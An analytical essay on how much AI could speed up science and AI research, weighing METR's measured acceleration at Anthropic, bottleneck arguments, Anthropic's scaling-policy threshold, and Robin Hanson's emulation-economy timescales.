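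OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. The work before trials, from first research to a candidate drug, usually takes at least five or six years, but one company using AI reported doing it in 18 months. If trials stayed the same length, that saving would cut the total from about 13 years to 9, making development about 1.4 times as fast. If trials also took only one year, the total would be two and a half years, making development about five times as fast. If half of all drugs succeeded in trials instead of a tenth, the same trials would yield five times as many medicines, but each medicine would take as long as before to reach patients.

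The forecast counts its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which Amodei thought in 2024 could come as early as 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية* reports that he told an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026 that he did not expect the compression within two years but that it might come a decade later. A date of 2036 would be at the late end of the essay's range for an aggressive timeline, 7 to 12 years from 2024. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he told the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around them. In August he repeated the original forecast, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate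 most human illnesses*. Events have therefore neither confirmed nor refuted it.

### The novelty bottleneck

Human judgement may limit research even where nobody has to wait for an experiment. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a project as a long series of decisions. Some are novel, meaning that an AI cannot predict what the person in charge would want. People must make those decisions, check the AI's output and correct its errors. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time, so people must keep checking throughout. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but a project twice as large still takes twice the human effort as long as some decisions are novel.

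Liang then supposes that about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and 10 per cent is insights that must come one after another. Under Amdahl's law, this would limit the speedup to tenfold, which matches Amodei's forecast. The match is weak support for either figure, because Liang assumed the 10 per cent rather than measuring it. Physical delays would be an additional limit.

Liang expects the bottleneck to weaken if AI systems learn while they work, or where machines can check the results, as in mathematics. The bottleneck also limits the gains from running more AIs more than the gains from running them faster. Liang accepts that an AI thinking a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of successive insights in a few days. If the AI researchers in the running example can supply the insights themselves, they will work through a chain of insights ten times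 as fast as people because of their serial speed.

### Averages between fields and sequences within projects

Suppose AI makes half of all research 3 times faster and the other half 30 times faster. If the halves are separate fields, the average speed-up is 16.5. But if every advance needs both kinds of work in sequence, and each used to take half the time, the speed-up is

1 / (0.5/3 + 0.5/30) ≈ 5.5

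The slow half now takes ten-elevenths of the time. Doubling the speed of the fast half to 60 would raise the average of the two speeds to 31.5, but the speed-up of the whole sequence to only 5.7.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the ordinary average when they argue that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. They say a decade could contain a century of progress with no advance in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough. This argument is sound if progress means a list of discoveries, but weaker if it means productivity, the measure they use for progress-years. They concede in a footnote that a sector can shrink as its productivity rises, if people don't buy much more of what it makes.

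Slow sectors can greatly reduce the overall pace of progress. Suppose productivity in two equal sectors grows at 3 and 30 times the usual 1.25 per cent a year, and people always buy the sectors' products in fixed proportions. After ten years, the fast sector's products are so cheap that they account for only 3 per cent of spending, and the overall pace has fallen from 16.5 times the usual rate to about 4. The decade contains 83 progress-years, instead of the 165 it would have contained at the initial pace. Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, but Jones also expects slow sectors to hold back the whole economy. He calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Similarly, a cure for heart disease adds fewer years of life if dementia remains untreatable.

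MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that abundant AI labour would produce much better experiments. This is a stronger reply, because better experiments would reduce the fixed share itself. If a tenth of research time is fixed and better planning achieves the same result with a fifth of the waiting, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 50 times. AI researchers would have plenty of time for this planning, since one working at ten times human speed has 30 subjective months during a three-month experiment to analyse old data and prepare the next step.

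Laboratories could also run experiments in parallel instead of in successive rounds, but they would need many more of them. Suppose a method has four stages with five options at each. Researchers who test one stage at a time need four rounds and 20 experiments. To finish in a single round, they would have to test all 625 combinations at once. That may be worthwhile with automated equipment and cheap samples, but it is unlikely to be for trials on patients.

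The third remedy that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose is simulation, which replaces slow experiments with computation. Their best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output, but note that experiments still reveal details that matter for drugs. Simulating a whole cell is much harder. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025), biologists largely cannot predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium, and a virtual cell will first require many more real experiments. Simulation could therefore reduce the share of biological research that takes fixed time late in a fast decade, but it would help less in the first few years, while laboratories are still collecting the data.

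### Mathematics, software, drugs and factories

Mathematics has almost no steps that take a fixed time, since a computer can check a formal proof as soon as an AI system has written it. AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026 without needing a laboratory. Most of the speed-up in thinking should therefore carry over to the field as a whole, though people will still need time to understand the results and decide what to do with them.

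Software development is nearly as fast until other people have to rely on the result. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system in eight days, and automated tests can run within minutes. But some faults appear only after months of ordinary use, so a hospital or a bank would have reason to adopt such a system more slowly than AI could write it.

AI companies began with the parts of drug development that can go faster. Anthropic's partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute use AI agents to reduce delays in analysing data, labelling it and coordinating work, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). This should bring more candidate drugs to trials. Unless trials change too, a large increase in candidates would leave drugs waiting for patients and trial sites.

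Construction limits how quickly manufacturing can expand. OpenAI will get no computing power from its 2026 agreement with Cerebras until factories have made the chips and builders have connected them to electricity. If a plant takes one year to design and two to build, designing it a hundred times faster shortens the project from 36 months to just over 24. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build more robots and factories without human labour, which would speed up construction too. In 2025, though, they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, and existing factories would have to make the first large generation of better ones. Laboratories would face the same delay, because the robots and instruments they need to run more experiments also come from factories.

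## Checking the estimate against measured acceleration

Nobody knows the strength of crowding, the rate of depletion or the fixed share of research time well enough to trust a predicted compression ratio on its own. Measurements can partly check the prediction. AI research is the natural field for this check because AI companies already rely heavily on their own models and test each new model on many of the same benchmarks.

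### How to measure a compression ratio

The measurement starts with a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. An analyst plots these scores against the dates on which the models became available, fits one straight line to a reference period and another to recent models, and divides the slopes:

compression ratio = recent points per year / earlier points per year

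*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, they used to gain about 15 points a year. If we count 15 points as one year of progress, a calendar year at the recent rate brings 1.9 years of progress. This unit is based only on Anthropic's own history, and it differs from both the tenfold gain in effective compute and the 1.25 per cent rise in productivity used earlier.

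Individual scores are imprecise, so the slopes are too. Epoch AI, which designed the best-known index, gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134, with a range from 130 to 139. That range is twice as wide as the roughly four-point gap between this version and the one released four months earlier.

If one model scores well above the trend, progress may have sped up, or a single improvement may have raised scores once without changing the slope of the trend. Epoch AI compared several such patterns and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models showed both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but other curves also fitted some of the measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth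 rate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

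The team saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how much computing power AI agents used. It also held about 15 interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic refused a few of its data requests.

METR measured acceleration using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

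Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that only Anthropic's staff could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, so a delay before public release would not make progress look slower.

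METR's overall estimate draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in the index result of 1.9, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.7, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

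METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The timing fits AI assistance, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But METR thought other causes also played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

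### Jumps, baselines and redactions

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Comparing slopes also requires a point to mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

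Rodriguez describes another reading, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos, a large Anthropic model, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If the old rate were 15 points a year, the new rate would be 21, and a single jump of 8 points would account for the rest of a 29-point year.

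Ord's reading affects forecasts more than the estimate for the past year. That year would still contain almost two years of progress at the earlier rate, but the next would contain only 1.4 years unless another jump came. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether Ord is right, since a company can increase its computing power steadily on average while using it for occasional very large runs. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the graph well, but that the newer models make a jump without a change in slope unlikely.

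The choice of baseline is a more serious problem because it affects the explanation for the acceleration as well as its measured size. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year and still growing in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's trend also became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

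METR's own figures give this objection some support. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

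| Method | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, main index estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump and then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Anthropic allowed METR to publish the index, so outsiders can debate it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details of algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

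The redactions matter most for the 80 per cent attributed to AI. Several people have refitted the graph or checked the trend against public scores, but outsiders cannot repeat METR's reasoning about causes. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration more strongly than it supports the claim that AI caused most of it.

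The index also covers mainly tasks that a program can grade. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that this could overstate the real improvement, since a model may get better at tests faster than at choosing a research question. The index could instead understate the improvement. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

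### Why a twelvefold personal gain does not bring twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort, using emoji reactions, and because gains in individual work do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

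A large gain in speed can bring a smaller gain in value. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try many more ideas. The additional experiments are useful, but on average they are probably worth less than those people already thought worth two days of work. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

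Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). If code and all other work contributed equally to research, and the other work stayed the same, eight times the code would multiply research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In all of Kwa's own models, research output more than doubles, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

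The gain shrinks again when research labour is converted into AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires software to advance two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks depletion may raise the necessary gain to about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

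The same reasoning can start from labour instead. The table assumes that software supplies half of AI progress, that software progress speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour, and that hardware grows at its usual rate. It leaves out depletion.

| Gain in each researcher's speed | Speed-up of software | Speed-up of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
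| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

A twelvefold gain therefore fits METR's estimate of about 2, as Cotra also observes. This only weakly supports the polls, because a threefold gain also gives a result within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If labour matters less than experiments, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a twelvefold gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.6.

Cotra's tenfold gain is in speed, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less because of crowding. The gain resembles serial speed in the running example, but it describes people working with AI, who must still read the results and decide what to try next.

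Controlled experiments normally measure individual gains better than polls do. METR (2026) found that such experiments have become difficult to run, because many software developers refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expect AI to help them most may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. Some participants also run several AI agents at once, so nobody can say accurately how long each task took. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

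Surveys have not provided a reliable measure of acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Its criticisms included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Contrary evidence from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

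Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The October report is better evidence about the pace up to that point because it rests on an index, while Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figure. Both accounts could be correct, since Google released more models in between, and AI can contribute a great deal to a company's progress without raising the overall rate.

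Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge the benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the original *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's task tests predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a program must be able to grade the answers. The comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, so it does not directly contradict METR's finding, but it gives a reason to expect that the pace of useful research has risen less than the index.

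### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models, includes a threshold based on a compression ratio. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra explains that the acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely.

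Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator already stood at 1.97. In that version, Anthropic said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

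In early November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of a measured ratio of 2 than METR's study is. But a rule that required a confirmed ratio would take effect only after months of faster progress.

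### A forecast of six years in two

Forecasters have considered a larger acceleration, in which two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, they gave this a probability of 18 per cent. That figure is conditional on a further assumption about the future, so it is not their overall probability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes, in introducing its own pilot study, that some economic models predict even faster progress, with many years' worth in a few months.

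Six years of progress in two is an average compression ratio of 3. METR's central estimate is lower, at 1.9, and covers one company, Anthropic, for one year. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a second year, the two years would contain 3.8 years of progress at its earlier rate. To reach six, the second year alone would have to contain 4.1 years.

The reference periods also differ. According to nostalgebraist, the trend for the best models from any company became about twice as steep in 2024. If progress from 2018 to 2024 was mostly at the slower rate, the later pace is already about twice the forecast's baseline, and a further 1.5-fold increase would bring it to three times the baseline. Epoch AI's fitted trends are not enough to check this properly, because their data begin in 2023.

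Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi, and later said he had been seriously wrong. But one company's result cannot show whether the 18 per cent, a conditional forecast for AI as a whole, was too low.

### From a ratio of two to full automation

The 1.7-fold acceleration attributed to AI implies that software is advancing about 2.4 times as fast as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the research input. The measured speed-up exceeds that limit, which is evidence against the most pessimistic case for bottlenecks. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had also given its researchers more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests it may have.

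The ratio does not measure how much faster research would go without people. By Amdahl's law, someone who is truly 12 times as productive can still be doing up to a twelfth of their original work unaided. Full automation would remove that work, and research labour could then rise much further. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, overall AI progress would then be about 4.5 times as fast as before if hardware kept growing. But as labour becomes abundant, the shortage of computing power for experiments limits research more, so the next tenfold gain in labour could add less than the last.

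A steeper line also does not imply a self-sustaining loop. Rodriguez describes how two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. That sequence requires the pace to keep rising, whereas METR's main estimate fits a single straight line, meaning a constant pace, to the period since October 2025. METR saw signs that the speed-up might be increasing and foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

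Even after full automation, an index might take months to show whether the feedback loop was strengthening. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take less than four months and make software progress at most 36 per cent faster. METR's interval for Anthropic is much wider than that, from 1.5 to 2.8, even with a full year of data.

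## How long a fast period lasts in calendar and subjective years

A compression ratio of ten brings less than one progress-year if it lasts a month, and a hundred if it lasts a decade. An estimate of how much could change therefore needs the length of the fast period as well as its pace. If *c* is the compression ratio and *s* is serial speed, both of which can change over time, then

progress-years = ∫ c dt

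subjective years for one mind = ∫ s dt

The table adds up the years in a hypothetical case where the pace rises for four years and then falls, as it might if easy ideas ran out or software neared its limits. The AI researchers think at ten times human speed throughout.

| Calendar year | Compression ratio | Progress-years so far | Subjective years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
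| 3 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| 4 | 12 | 29 | 40 |
| 5 | 8 | 37 | 50 |
| 6 | 4 | 41 | 60 |
| 7 | 2 | 43 | 70 |
| 8 | 1 | 44 | 80 |

The ratio averages 5.5 over the eight years, for a total of 44 progress-years. Multiplying the peak ratio of 12 by eight years would overstate the total at 96. A steady ratio of 4 for eleven years would also give 44 progress-years. At that steady pace, technology would advance eight progress-years while a parliament spent two years on a law, compared with 22 at the peak in the table.

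Technology can also advance more slowly after a fast period than it did before. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value for depletion, if research effort returned to its original level after 44 progress-years, technology would advance at about a quarter of its original pace.

### Estimating the length of an era from economic history

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the fullest account of a society that lives on two time scales. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. These emulations take over most jobs, and humans live on their investments. Hanson expects this period to last a year or two, with the economy doubling about once a month.

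The pace is based partly on past economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three eras of steady growth to estimates of world output over two million years. The last column of the table compares each era's doubling time with that of the era before. No economy came before foraging, so Hanson compared it with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

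| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | about 140 |

If the next era brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That calculation starts from the model's doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was then doubling about every 15 years. Hanson explained the gap by saying the economy was partway through a slow transition to the faster rate. Output now takes about 23 years to double, so the predicted acceleration has not appeared.

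Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses the 15-year figure and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. It concludes that output would double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. The book's one month is within this corrected range, towards the fast end.

The length of the era depends on how many doublings it contains. The article counts nine for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. Seven to ten doublings would take seven to ten months at one a month, and between five months and two and a half years over the corrected range of doubling times, so "a year or two" is a fair reading of the pattern. One year of monthly doublings would multiply output about 4,000-fold, which would take about 280 years at today's growth rate.

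The pattern itself is weak evidence. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and he writes in the abstract of his paper that the history only "weakly suggests" a new era. A participant in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are so bad. The number of doublings is a particularly poor guide, because in Hanson's preferred version of the model it would have put the end of the industrial era in 1976 or 1996.

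Hanson also argues from production. *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) explains that scarce land held back farming economies, and that scarce skilled labour holds back industrial ones, because extra machines add less and less output when there are too few people to run them. Factories that make computers for emulations would increase labour as fast as capital and remove this limit.

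How fast the economy grows depends on how quickly factories can copy themselves. Hanson's book, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), cites a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Recent estimates for whole economies are slower. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and that very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gets a doubling time of about a year from data on American industries, or about two years if people save at a moderate rate. At one doubling a year, ten doublings would take a decade, compared with ten months at one doubling a month.

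### A subjective century in each doubling

Hanson expects typical emulations to run at 1,000 times human speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he estimates that their useful careers last perhaps a subjective century, after which their minds become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. If an emulation ran much slower than 1,000 times human speed, its job would change before its career ended.

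At that speed, a calendar month contains about 83 subjective years (1,000/12), so "a century" is a slight exaggeration. An era of one or two calendar years contains 1,000 or 2,000 subjective years.

By the same reasoning, the growth rate matters less. If the economy doubled once a year, an emulation running at 100 times human speed could fit a hundred-year career into one doubling. Ten doublings would take ten calendar years and still contain a thousand subjective years. If employers choose speeds this way, the era's subjective length depends mainly on the number of doublings, which is the weaker of Hanson's two estimates from history.

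An emulation's hardware costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 at human speed and supplies about as much labour. High speed therefore does not cause the fast growth. Hanson lists as a myth the idea that faster minds would greatly raise growth.

A fast emulation would also see less change during its life than people do now. Its economy would double every calendar month, but the emulation would experience that month as 83 subjective years. Over 83 years, a person in an economy that doubles every 15 years sees output double five or six times. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, therefore expects the world to seem more stable to emulations than ours does to us.

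Distance would matter more to emulations than to humans. At the typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, two emulations would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light makes that round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. An eight-hour flight would feel like eleven months. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities.

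### Whether better AI would end the era at once

Some critics thought the era of emulations would be too short to matter, because fast emulated researchers would build better AI within hours. Hanson replied by counting how many times the economy would double before then. He thought ordinary AI research, at past rates, needed about three centuries to reach human level, or twenty doublings of 15 years each. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. Faster growth would shorten each doubling to a month, but not reduce their number unless AI research sped up more than the rest of the economy.

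He allowed for some extra speed-up, since researchers could inspect emulated brains and experiment on them, but he doubted that this would even double the relative pace of AI research. If it did, five doublings would remain, which he counted as at least five subjective centuries of cultural change, though at 83 years each they make about 420 years. He also argued that there could be more doublings. If half of economic growth came from making more emulations, the economy would double twice for each doubling's worth of innovation, and the ten remaining doublings would become twenty.

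The critics imagined a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and running a million times as fast. They would supply 100 billion times as much labour as a thousand average human researchers, and finish three centuries of that group's work in a tenth of a second. Hanson objected that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Where economists had measured it, progress seemed to rise roughly with the square root of the number of researchers (a crowding exponent of 0.5). He added that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that countries that spend more on research do not grow much faster.

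Diminishing returns alone would not make the era long, though. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries of work would take only about eight hours. Hanson's stronger reply is that a million emulations at a million times human speed would need as much hardware as a trillion at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them, and by then much of the era would already have passed.

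Ordinary AI systems already do original mathematics and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the premise that emulations would come first no longer holds. Five subjective centuries is therefore not a forecast for the present. Hanson's way of counting can still be useful because it shows that a faster economy shortens the calendar time to the next technology without necessarily reducing the amount of economic change before that technology arrives.

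### Laws, retirees and the slowest minds

To stay in force for one calendar year, a rule would have to survive a thousand subjective years of use by emulations running at the typical speed. Suppose the chance that someone finds a way to defeat the rule is one in a thousand per subjective year. The rule would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years among humans, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting one calendar year among these emulations. To raise that to 90 per cent, its designers would have to reduce the risk to about one in 9,500 per subjective year. A rule could do better if its users repaired faults as they found them, but the repairs would have to happen at the users' speed. If a human parliament took two years to amend the law, the emulations would wait two thousand subjective years for the repair.

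In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects organisations to put fast minds in key positions, which would marginalise slow human committees and regulators. He also expects rulers to run faster than their subordinates, and thinks emulations might weight votes by speed. If humans voted under the same system, eight million typical emulations would have as many votes as eight billion people.

Human life would change much less. In his book, Hanson expects most changes in human behaviour during the era to come from outside, through wars, prices and new products, because people would have too little time to adapt in other ways. Emulations that could no longer compete for work would retire to slower speeds, which would cost less.

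Running an emulation at half speed roughly halves its computing cost, but its memories take up as much storage as before. Once storage is the larger cost, slowing the emulation further saves little, so the slowest reasonable speed is about where the two costs are equal. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson calculated this speed from estimates of the brain's memory and computing. The result ranges from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

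| Mind | Speed (human = 1) | Experience of a two-year era |
|---|---|---|
| Typical working emulation | 1,000 | 2,000 years |
| Human | 1 | 2 years |
| Slowest emulation, high estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 1 minute |
| Slowest emulation, middle estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 milliseconds |
| Slowest emulation, low estimate | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.6 microseconds |

Grace illustrates the range with the age of the universe, which would seem to last between an hour and a thousand years, with a middle estimate of a year. The hour and the year are about right, but the thousand years should be about 14,000, since the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the highest speed in the range is a millionth of a human's.

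The calculation assumes that the price of storage relative to computing stays roughly what it is now. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson says this ratio has hardly changed in four decades. He compares slow retirees to ghosts, partly because a war or revolution could end their lives after very little subjective time. He expects them to help humans promote stability, since both groups face the same danger. But the slowest retirees would make poor allies, because an emulation that experiences the whole era as one minute cannot follow a dispute or move its savings. It would depend entirely on rules that faster minds kept or changed.

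### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, natural resources and many other bottlenecks to prevent it, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. Caplan replied on Econlib that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He thought one in a million would be generous odds for monthly doubling, even if emulations arrived.

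The earlier transitions support Hanson only in part, because they took centuries or millennia, which left time to remove each obstacle. Energy could quickly become a new obstacle. If energy use grew in step with output, the economy would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 13 doublings. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson doubts that energy would limit an era of a year or two, because he expects emulations to use much less energy than a brain at the same speed. At monthly doubling, however, a tenfold gain in efficiency would postpone the limit by little more than three months.

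Caplan's claim on Econlib that the economy will never double even once a year is also hard to defend, given the estimates for automated factories. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider an acceleration of about tenfold and weigh nine arguments against it, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Evidence for such an acceleration would not establish Hanson's monthly doubling, which would be a 180-fold acceleration from a doubling time of 15 years.

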